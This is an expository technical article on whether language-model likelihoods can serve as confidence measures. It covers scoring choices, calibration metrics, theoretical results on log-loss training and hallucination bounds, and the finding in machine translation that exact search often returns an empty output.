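# Language-model likelihoods as confidence measures, and the biases that distort them

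## What a likelihood is and what a confidence measure must do

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and each token has a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, which researchers call its likelihood or sequence probability. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities as it writes. Likelihood is therefore an obvious candidate for a confidence measure. Users could trust answers with a high likelihood and have someone check those with a low one. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar use, in which a system declines to answer when its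 confidence score is poor and passes the case to a human operator.

Whether likelihoods can serve as confidence measures is mostly an empirical question, but some of the disagreement comes from definitions. People compute several scores from the same token probabilities, and they want at least two different things from a confidence score.

### From tokens to the likelihood of a text

At each step the model takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and assigns a raw score to every token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The program picks a token, appends it and repeats. For an output y made of tokens y₁ to y_L, after a prompt x, the chain rule of probability gives

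p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁ … y_{L−1}) × p(end | x, y)

The last factor is the probability of the end-of-sequence token, a special token with which the model ends its output. This factor is easy to forget, but without it the product is only the probability that the output starts with the given text. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) shows this with a question about where to find St. Peter's Basilica and the Sistine Chapel. In its toy model, the output starts with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then ends with probability 0.6 or goes on to "city" with probability 0.4, and after "city" it always ends. So the complete answer "vatican" has likelihood 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.32. Without the end token, "vatican" would get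 0.8, which includes the probability of "vatican city".

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory*, call this quantity a prefix probability and define it as the total probability of all texts that begin with the given sequence. Here, that total is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. Published work does not always make clear whether a score includes the end token, as Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues point out, so two papers that both report "sequence probability" may have computed different quantities.

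The product of many numbers below 1 quickly becomes very small, so software stores the logarithm of each token's probability and adds the logarithms instead of multiplying the probabilities. The sum is the text's log-probability, which ranks texts in the same order as the likelihood.

### The probability of a wording and the probability of truth

A likelihood of 0.48 for "vatican" is the probability that this model, given this prompt, produces exactly this string. The calculation does not involve Rome itself or whether the statement is true.

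*Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) distinguishes uncertainty about a claim, such as whether a vaccine will work, from uncertainty over how to express the claim, which is what log-probabilities measure. When a claim has many possible phrasings, each one may get a low probability even if the model almost always makes that claim. For example, "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" split the probability of a single answer (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*).

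Rewording an answer can greatly change its probability. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) gave a model a short story about a man who had practised for months for his driving exam, and asked for a description of him. The model gave the correct option, "devoted", a probability of 0.04. When they reworded it as "dedicated", the probability rose to 0.94. One remedy is to add up the probabilities of all the paraphrases, which Jiang and colleagues did with paraphrases made by translating each answer into another language and back. This remedy is limited because, as Lin, Hilton and Evans note, the set of paraphrases of a complex claim is vast and has no clear boundary.

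Probability also spreads out when a question has several correct answers that differ in meaning. If a question asks for an example of a desert animal, many answers are correct, so no single one needs a high likelihood. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 539 questions in two matched versions, one with a unique answer and one that accepted any of several. It measured how well a score picks out the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. Averaged over five models, sequence probability scored 0.58 on the questions with a unique answer and 0.42 on the others. This is fairly good evidence because the two versions hardly differ in topic or format.

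*Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) extends the argument by distinguishing three distributions over the same words. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A model continuing a story about the coin should write "heads" as often as human writers would, which may not be 70% of the time. A model predicting the next toss as accurately as possible should always answer "heads", which means giving it a probability of 1. A user who wants a confidence measure needs the third distribution, in which heads has its actual probability of 0.7. On this view, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one date of birth has not necessarily failed, because it is giving its best guess and the probability does not measure how often such guesses are right. Wagner and Abend propose that the model state its confidence in words or numbers, though they concede that these stated confidences are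 often poorly calibrated too.

That argument concerns what likelihoods should be under an ideal objective. It does not settle how closely they follow the truth in actual models, and there is evidence that they carry some information about the world. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), almost all the models gave plausible sentences higher probabilities than implausible ones. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) reports the same sensitivity in five older models, along with strong effects of sentence length and other surface features that do not appear in human judgements of plausibility. Plausibility is also a weaker property than truth, since a plausible sentence can be false. A likelihood is best read as evidence about correctness mixed with a good deal of information about phrasing, and most experiments on the subject try to measure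 how much of each it contains.

### Turning token probabilities into one score

An answer of twenty tokens comes with twenty probabilities, and the user wants one number. Sequence probability, the plain product, is the simplest choice. Its drawback is that long texts get low values almost regardless of their content, so many researchers use the length-normalised likelihood, which is the L-th root of the product:

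(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)

The geometric mean of the token probabilities is the exponential of the average log-probability per token. Its reciprocal is perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts a text. *LITCAB* (Liu, Khalifa and Wang, 2023) uses the geometric mean as the confidence for phrases and sentences. For paragraphs, it first splits the text into separate claims and computes one mean for each, because a paragraph can contain both true and false statements.

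Another option is to use only the probability of the least likely token, on the idea that one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong. *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) includes this score in its comparison of confidence measures for code.

Mean token entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over the whole vocabulary at each position, averaged over positions. The entropy at one position is −Σ p(v) log p(v), where v runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the chosen token had probability 0.5. If one other token had the remaining half, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If fifty other tokens shared it equally, the entropy is 2.65. The first three scores are the same in both cases because they use only the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Higher entropy means lower confidence, so users flip the sign or rescale it.

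When the possible answers are known in advance, as in a multiple-choice test, the likelihoods can also be renormalised over the listed candidates. Jiang and colleagues divide each candidate's likelihood by the sum over the whole list, so in a list of two candidates, likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.005 become 0.80 and 0.20. The result looks much more like a confidence, but it only compares the options with one another, so the values sum to 1 even if every option is wrong. It can also be badly wrong when the correct answer is on the list. On a biology question with four options, the T5 model in their study put 1.00 on "respiration" and 0.00 on the correct answer, "photosynthesis".

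The choice among these scores can reverse a verdict. The table compares three invented texts, counting the end token among the tokens.

| Score | Three tokens at 0.9 | Twenty tokens at 0.95 | Nineteen tokens at 0.99, one at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Least likely token | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The three-token text has twice the sequence probability of the twenty-token text. The longer text has the higher geometric mean because each of its tokens was more probable. The last column could be a fluent sentence with a doubtful year in it. The average, 0.88, barely reflects the doubtful token, while the minimum is that token's probability.

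Both orderings of the first two texts are arithmetically correct. The product is a true probability, and a model really is less likely to reproduce the particular twenty-token text than the shorter one. The geometric mean is a rate per token, not the probability of any event. In the Vatican example, the normalised values are √0.48 = 0.69 for "vatican" and ∛0.32 = 0.68 for "vatican city". They add up to 1.38, so they cannot be the probabilities of two alternative answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) accordingly describes length normalisation as an ad hoc solution.

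The distortion affects any method that adds up probabilities. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues sampled answers to 500 trivia questions and measured uncertainty as the probability left over for answers that did not appear in the sample. With plain products of token probabilities and the end token included, this measure predicted which answers were right about as well as an established entropy method. With length normalisation and no end token, it was the worst method they tried, and it got worse as they drew more samples.

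### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score can be good in two ways. Its values can match accuracy, so that answers given 70% confidence are correct 70% of the time, or it can rank correct answers above incorrect ones. A score with one of these properties may lack the other.

A confidence measure is calibrated when its values are the right size. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers sort answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Points on the diagonal show perfect calibration, and points below it show overconfidence. The diagram does not show how many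 answers each bin holds.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

For example, a model might give 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second are right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.20 and 0.05. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

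The Brier score, which doesn't use bins, is the mean squared difference between each confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. For these 100 answers the score is 0.25, the same as if every answer had been given a confidence of 0.5. Better calibration and better separation of right from wrong answers both lower the score, so you can't tell from a change in the score alone which of the two changed.

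The usual measure of ranking alone is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The example has 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones, which make 2,304 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 756 pairs and ties in 1,152, so the AUROC is 0.58.

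Squaring every confidence turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.6 into 0.36 but keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that AUROC stays the same under every strictly increasing transformation, and that such transformations can change the Brier score. The table shows the effect on the 100 answers of squaring once, squaring twice, and, for comparison, giving every answer a confidence equal to the overall accuracy.

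| Confidence on the 100 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9 and 0.6) | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.58 |
| Squared (0.81 and 0.36) | 0.142 | 0.247 | 0.58 |
| Squared twice (0.66 and 0.13) | 0.195 | 0.297 | 0.58 |
| 0.64 on every answer | 0.000 | 0.230 | 0.50 |

The first squaring barely changes the ECE, but only because the changes in the two groups happen to nearly offset each other. The larger group becomes less overconfident, while the smaller one goes from slightly overconfident to badly underconfident. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Lin, Lan and colleagues stress. With all 100 squared confidences in a single bin, the two errors cancel. Average confidence is then 0.63 and accuracy is 0.64, so the ECE drops to 0.01.

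The constant in the last row has the best ECE and the best Brier score in the table, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. By contrast, *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes a score that ranks cases perfectly but is very poorly calibrated, because it is slightly above 0.5 for every positive case and slightly below 0.5 for every negative one.

The distinction between scale and order matters a lot for likelihoods. A text of 100 tokens at 0.95 each has a sequence probability of 0.006, but we would expect more than six in a thousand such answers to be right. Raw products will therefore have a very poor ECE on long answers, which is little evidence of whether they are useful. If they put answers in a good order, a set of answers already marked right or wrong is enough to correct the scale. Vashurin and colleagues do this by grouping such answers by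 score and reporting the average quality of each group as the confidence. A bad order is harder to fix because no increasing function of the score will change it.

How well a confidence score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones depends on the score as well as the model. Bouchard and colleagues had models solve 1,055 Python problems and counted a program as correct if it passed all its tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, sequence probability (the paper focuses on the length-normalised form) had an AUROC of only 0.58, while the probability of the least likely token had 0.76. For GPT-4o, sequence probability scored slightly higher, at 0.73 against 0.71. A poor result for one score is therefore weak evidence that the token probabilities hold no information about correctness.

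Anything that raises or lowers likelihoods for reasons unrelated to correctness can stop them from ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Two suspected distortions, a preference for short outputs and a preference for frequent words, came to light in machine translation. Jiang and colleagues treat both as well attested in models trained to maximise likelihood. A third is confidence that rises on wrong answers as well as right ones. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that the probability of the chosen option rose when models wrote out their reasoning first, and rose more when that option was wrong.

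## Theory: what likelihood training guarantees and what it does not

Language models first learn by predicting human-written text one token at a time. A model with only this training is a base model. Most developers then apply post-training, which uses examples, human preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. The first stage scores each prediction by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The theoretical case for treating likelihoods as confidences depends on the mathematical properties of this score.

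### Log loss as a proper scoring rule

For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a model that gives heads the probability q has an average log loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q). The loss is 0.693 for q = 0.5, 0.611 for q = 0.7, 0.765 for q = 0.9 and 1.389 for q = 0.99, with its minimum at exactly q = 0.7. A scoring rule is called proper if its expected value is best when the stated probabilities are the true ones. Log loss is proper, and no other probabilities score as well as the true ones. Accuracy does not favour the true probability in this way, because it counts only whether the favoured outcome occurs and so scores q = 0.51 and q = 0.99 the same.

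The same holds for whole texts. Let p be the distribution of the training text and q the model's distribution. Then

expected log loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, which no model can change. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that the log losses of the tokens add up to the log loss of the text, so predicting tokens and predicting whole documents have the same optimum.

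A model that reached this optimum would be calibrated at the token level. Whenever it gave a token a probability of 30%, that token would come next in human text 30% of the time. This guarantee is about what people write, so if 60% of the passages on some topic repeat a misconception, the ideal model gives the misconception 60%. Token-level calibration is also easy to achieve. Kalai and Vempala give the example of old trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated at the token level, even though they mostly write gibberish.

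No real model reaches the optimum, because training searches only among the distributions that a given network can represent. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) replaced the global optimum with the weaker, local condition that no simple adjustment of the model's predictions would lower its loss by much. They proved that a predictor that meets this condition is close to calibrated, and that a nearly calibrated predictor nearly meets it.

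*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising next-token loss can produce a model whose output no test of limited size can reliably distinguish from the training text by examining the next k tokens. The theorem applies to recurrent networks, an older design than today's models, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of a given size. The bound on the model's running time also grows exponentially with k. Passing every such test shows only that the output resembles the training text, including its errors.

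### From tokens to meanings

A user wants to know whether an answer is right, however it is worded. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to explain how training on tokens could lead to calibration about meanings. One step of its argument is proved, and the other two are only partly supported.

They start with a function B that maps each answer to a meaning class, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in the same class. The probability of a class is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts in it:

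π(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all texts z with B(z) = k

The largest of these sums is the model's semantic confidence on the question x. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence is calibrated in the usual sense, with the top class counted as the answer. The definition covers only the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues think calibration over the whole distribution of classes is too strong a property to hold in general.

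Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of questions but right on only 60% of them. On each question, multiplying the probability of every text in the top class by 6/7 and that of every other text by 4/3 lowers the top class to 60% and keeps the total at 1. The loss then rises by ln(7/6), or 0.154, when the top class is right and falls by ln(4/3), or 0.288, when it is wrong. With 60% of the answers right, the average loss drops by about 0.023 per question, so the miscalibrated model did not have the lowest possible loss.

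The proved step is that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B exactly when no adjustment of this type, one that raises or lowers the weight of the top class by an amount depending only on the confidence, can reduce its loss. As the weight of the top class increases, the loss changes at a rate equal to confidence minus accuracy. That rate is zero only when the two are equal, and because the loss is convex in the adjustment, a point with zero slope is a minimum. The theorem holds for any model and any B, so by itself it gives no reason to think that a particular model is calibrated.

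That reason has to come from the second step, the assumption that base models have no easy improvements left. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a related theorem: if small networks can represent a set of adjustments, then minimising the loss over somewhat larger networks gives a model that those adjustments barely improve. The theorem describes the best network in a family, which training may not find. Training also has to pick up quite small gains, since an error of ten percentage points in the example adds only 0.023 to the log loss. Similarly, in the quantitative version of the equivalence, the calibration error allowed shrinks only with the square root of the reduction in loss still available.

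The third step is to identify which improvements are easy. A model writes token by token, so to make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token, before the wording is settled. This requires, for each candidate token, the chance that an answer continuing with that token will end up in the top class. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a small circuit can compute the adjustment given these chances. The adjustment is therefore easy to represent, but whether a model would learn it in training remains open.

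This argument implies that a model should be calibrated when it can estimate, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed over meanings, even if it cannot tell which answer is correct. A model can probably do this for "What is the capital of France?" but probably not for a long calculation.

### Three predictions and their test

Nakkiran and colleagues drew three predictions from this. Base models should be semantically calibrated on ordinary questions. Post-training with rewards or preferences can break the calibration, because those objectives are not log loss. A chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, can also break it, because the model often cannot predict its final answer until the reasoning is done.

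They tested base and post-trained ("instruct") models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families (the main text has "Gemini", but the list of models has Gemma). The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (hard factual questions). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, on the two mathematics datasets only, with a chain of thought. For each question, the researchers drew 50 answers, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. They used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and ran more than 650 evaluations.

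Only base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. The table gives a smoothed form of expected calibration error (ECE) for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2.

| Model and version | Word or phrase | Sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 |
| 8B, base | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| 14B, base | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| 4B, instruct | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
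| 8B, instruct | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B, instruct | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The base rows fit the theory very well. A model that must answer these hard problems immediately will often be wrong, but its confidence is off by only two or three points.

The instruct errors near 0.95 partly reflect a near-total failure at the one-word format. An overconfident model's error cannot exceed one minus its accuracy, so these models must have answered at most about 6% of the questions correctly. Other post-trained models had smaller errors. On the same dataset, the three errors for Mistral-Large-Instruct lie between 0.19 and 0.31.

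A cleaner comparison uses three models with a common origin: the base model Mistral-7B, a version trained further on example answers with log loss, and that second version after preference training with DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This suggests that the training objective caused the miscalibration, rather than instruction-following as such, though the comparison covers only one family of models.

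Chain of thought made base models underconfident. On GSM8K the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its lead over the other answers was often modest, so the confidence was well below the accuracy. Instruct models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration in these cases, but it also doesn't predict whether a model will be overconfident or underconfident.

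The researchers also tested the condition by training small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how each model's answers would be distributed. Where the add-on did badly, the model was usually poorly calibrated. The bad cases were the chain-of-thought runs and the smallest model answering in sentences, so the pattern comes mostly from the contrast between reasoning and immediate answers. Among base models that answered immediately, the more accurate ones were not visibly better calibrated.

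The confidence that proved calibrated in these results is a total over many wordings of an answer, estimated from 50 samples, rather than the likelihood of a single wording. If "Paris" has a likelihood of 0.40 and its paraphrases share another 0.30, the theory applies to the total of 0.70, not to the likelihood of the wording the user sees. The gap between the two may be small for one-word answers, which have few competing wordings, but it can be very large for sentences. The base models in the table were calibrated on sentences only because pooling removed this gap. Semantic entropy, a related measure, also pools sampled answers by meaning. Pooling takes more compute than using a single answer's likelihood, because the model has to answer each question many times.

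### Drift over long outputs

During training, a language model predicts each token from human-written text, but when it generates text, it predicts from tokens it produced itself. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, showed that a model can predict human-written text accurately and still drift badly when generating its own.

Their test compares the model's average log loss per word on human text with its entropy rate, the average negative log-probability per word that it gives to text it has sampled itself. The two would be equal if the model matched the language. The exponential of each average can be read as the number of plausible next words. On this scale, GPT-2 scored 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long outputs. Scores also rose for the three other models they tested, from 28.1 to 34.7 for the least affected.

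A worst-case example shows how a tiny error can do this. A model follows the true distribution perfectly, except that at each word it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching permanently to random words. This flaw adds only about 0.001 to the log loss per word on human text, so it would hardly show up in the usual measure. But in outputs of 1,000 words, 63% switch to random words before the end, and about 37% of all the words are random. In general, if the excess loss per word is at most ε, the gap between the two averages after T words can be of the order of √(εT) times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. This bound assumes nothing about the network and limits only how large the drift could be, so the evidence that drift actually happens comes from the measurements.

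Braverman and colleagues also proved that the mismatch can in principle be removed. Raising the probability of every whole text to a suitable power, and rescaling so that the total is 1, makes the two averages equal without raising the log loss. As in Nakkiran and colleagues' theorem, the optimum is where the slope of the loss is zero. But the rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts. A version that looks one word ahead needs less computation, and it cut the exponential measure by almost 20 points in a small model.

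Models much larger than GPT-2 still have this problem. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) repeated the measurement on base models of up to 72 billion parameters. On encyclopedia articles and stories, the larger models drifted about as fast as the smaller ones. On computer code, size helped moderately. They attribute the slow improvement to the long tail of rare items in text. A model may generate an item it saw only once in training, and must then continue from a context its training data barely covered. More data makes those items familiar but also introduces new rare ones. At a rate of improvement typical of their text results, cutting the error tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

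Post-training does the opposite. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the outputs but raised the log loss on human text, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. Lowering the sampling temperature, which favours probable tokens, had a similar effect.

A confidence score based on average log-probability per token can therefore fall as a base model's freely sampled text gets longer, whatever the question. Length normalisation does not correct for this, because the later tokens are less probable. The fall is partly informative, since errors also build up as the text gets longer. But neither paper measured whether individual answers were correct, so their results do not show how much of the fall is a useful warning of errors.

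### Why a calibrated model still produces falsehoods

Better calibration would not stop a model from making things up. Kalai and Vempala proved this for what they call arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday, which no one can derive from other facts by a rule.

Suppose that 20% of the facts in new text of this kind do not appear in the training data. A model that only repeated facts from its training data would never state a falsehood, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would give the facts it had seen a total probability of 1 when they make up only 80% of the facts in new text. A calibrated model has to leave roughly 20% of its probability for statements it has not seen. Nothing in the data separates the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

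The share of unseen facts is not directly observable, but a classic estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. This gives the simplest form of the bound, which holds with 99% probability for n training documents:

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Calibration here applies to facts, regardless of their wording. The statements that the model generates with a given probability must, on average, have that same probability in real text. The proof also assumes independent documents with at most one fact each, no errors in the training data, no prompt, and unseen statements that are all equally likely to be true. Assuming error-free data favors the model, since errors would only add falsehoods. The last assumption matters more, because a model could guess unseen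 facts well if they were predictable, such as what people with regular habits ate for lunch.

The bound is also useful only when falsehoods far outnumber facts. Each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, which makes the bound useless. *Innovation* (2026) examines a version of the theorem that drops part of the regularity assumption. That version gives no useful bound once the number of training documents exceeds roughly the number of unseen statements per fact.

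*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) revises the birthday case and adds prompts and the answer "I don't know". With 100 million training examples, of which 20% are birthdays that appear only once, its bound gives an error rate of at least 18% minus the miscalibration. No such minimum applies to facts that appear many times or follow from rules, such as sums, though models still get those wrong for other reasons.

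In the same paper, Kalai and colleagues analysed a classifier that labels a text valid if its likelihood is above a certain threshold, applied to a mixture of half valid texts and half randomly drawn errors. They proved that a base model's rate of generation errors is at least about twice this classifier's error rate, minus two terms that are usually small. So if a base model errs in 5% of its outputs, its likelihoods misclassify at most about 2.5% of the mixture. Likelihoods in a good base model must therefore carry a lot of information about validity. The result is less informative about the errors users see, because most random errors are texts the model would hardly ever write, whereas users have to spot the errors it does write, which tend to have higher likelihoods.

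All of this is consistent with reading probabilities as confidences. A calibrated model with no information about a birthday would spread its probability over the calendar, giving each date about 0.3%. Any date it wrote would almost certainly be wrong, and the low probability would be an accurate warning, but the text of the answer would not show that probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates, which is what a spread-out distribution would produce.

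The floor applies only to calibrated models. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise writes "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is not calibrated to human text. Post-training could in principle move models toward this behavior, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. These tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else, so any guess that might be right has a better expected score than "I don't know". They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points.

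Making a model less calibrated does not by itself make it more accurate, though. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compared two ways of disturbing a model's calibration. Upweighting reduced falsehoods modestly and unevenly, while the noise added to protect the privacy of training data increased them.

### Which conditions a user can check

The case for trusting a model's probabilities is strongest when log loss was its last training objective, the questions resemble its training text, and it can predict its own answers before writing them. The last training objective is often known, and most assistants fail that condition. Resemblance to the training text is hard to judge because developers seldom publish their training data, and it can be lacking even on familiar topics. For example, Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration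 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Whether a model can predict its own answers can be tested without knowing the correct ones, by training an add-on as they did, but this test requires access to the model's weights and has predicted calibration for one family of models on one dataset. Even when a model seems to meet all three conditions, the argument that it is calibrated is only plausible, because two of the steps from training to calibration are unproved. Someone still has to mark the model's answers to find out whether its confidences match its accuracy on a particular set of questions.

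## Exact search: the most likely output is often too short

If likelihood measured quality perfectly, a model's most likely output, called the mode of its distribution, would be its best answer. In 2019, two researchers found a machine translation model's mode for every sentence in a test set, and about half of the modes were empty text. This is strong evidence against treating likelihood as a measure of quality, but its implications for confidence scores depend on why the mode is so often empty.

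### How to find the mode

No program can score every possible output. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more outputs of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe. Translation programs therefore mostly use beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, say ten, extends each by every possible token, and keeps the ten most probable results. This is fast, but it can miss the most likely output by dropping its beginning at an early step.

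Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used a search that always finds the mode, the model's most likely output. Every token has a probability below 1, so each added token lowers the probability of the text. Once the search has found one complete output, it can therefore discard any partial output that is already less probable. In the Vatican example, the complete answer "vatican" has a likelihood of 0.48. The partial output "vatican city" has a likelihood of 0.32 before its end token, so no text that starts with those two words can be more likely than "vatican".

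The search is depth-first, so it follows one partial output to its end before turning to the next. Stahlberg and Byrne started it with the beam-search result as the best complete output so far. At every step, the search tried the end-of-sequence token first, because finding complete outputs early let it discard more partial ones. When nothing is left to explore, the best complete output is certain to be the mode.

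They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German with a Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, and penalises translations that are too short. Greedy search, in the first row, takes the most probable token at each step.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Mode missed | Empty outputs |
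|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search worked well only because it often failed to find the most likely output. Even with a beam width of 100, it missed that output for 53.6% of the sentences.

Other network designs had the same problem. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences with a recurrent network, 41.2% with a convolutional one and 25.8% with a larger, carefully tuned Transformer, which was also the best translator of the four. The problem was worst for long sentences, and above 40 tokens almost every mode was empty.

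Forbidding the empty output did not remove the bias toward short outputs. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many of the most probable ones were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. But when they fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 BLEU, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. This comparison covers only the 48% of sentences for which the slower search was feasible, and these were probably easier to translate. For those sentences at least, the most probable text of the right length was a good translation.

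Length normalisation helped nearly as much. On the same sentences, it raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU and brought the lengths close to those of the human translations. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that it does not fix the underlying model, since the result is still below the 37.0 of plain beam search. But the shortfall is small, and it seems to come from the normalised score rather than from searching too thoroughly, because beam search with the same normalisation scored 36.3.

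### Why an early stop is hard to outscore

An empty output consists of only the end-of-sequence token. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, give an example in which this token has a log-probability of −10.1 at the first position, a probability of about 0.00004. A full translation is more likely than the empty one only if its token log-probabilities sum to more than −10.1. Murray and Chiang compare this limit to a budget that the model has to set at the outset. A 20-token translation stays within the budget if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is above 0.60. For 40 tokens, the mean has to be above 0.78, which is difficult when most positions have several good continuations.

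A model that works token by token cannot use later tokens to reduce the total probability of a beginning it overrated, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must sum to 1. This is known as label bias. Murray and Chiang illustrate it with a toy model that translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. After reading only "un", the model must divide the probability between "a" and "an", for example 0.6 and 0.4. Three of the four words for the aircraft in its vocabulary, "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", follow "a", and each of those translations gets 0.2. Only "autogyro" follows "an", so "an autogyro" gets the full 0.4 and is the most likely translation. Stopping is the extreme case, because an ended text has only one continuation, the empty one, which keeps all of the probability.

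This also explains why translation quality falls when the beam gets too wide. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) had already shown this drop, with the best width between 4 and about 30 depending on the languages. In Murray and Chiang's example, the empty output ranks 622nd after the first step, so a beam of ten drops it immediately, while a beam of 1,000 keeps it. By the third step, the correct translation has a lower score than the empty one.

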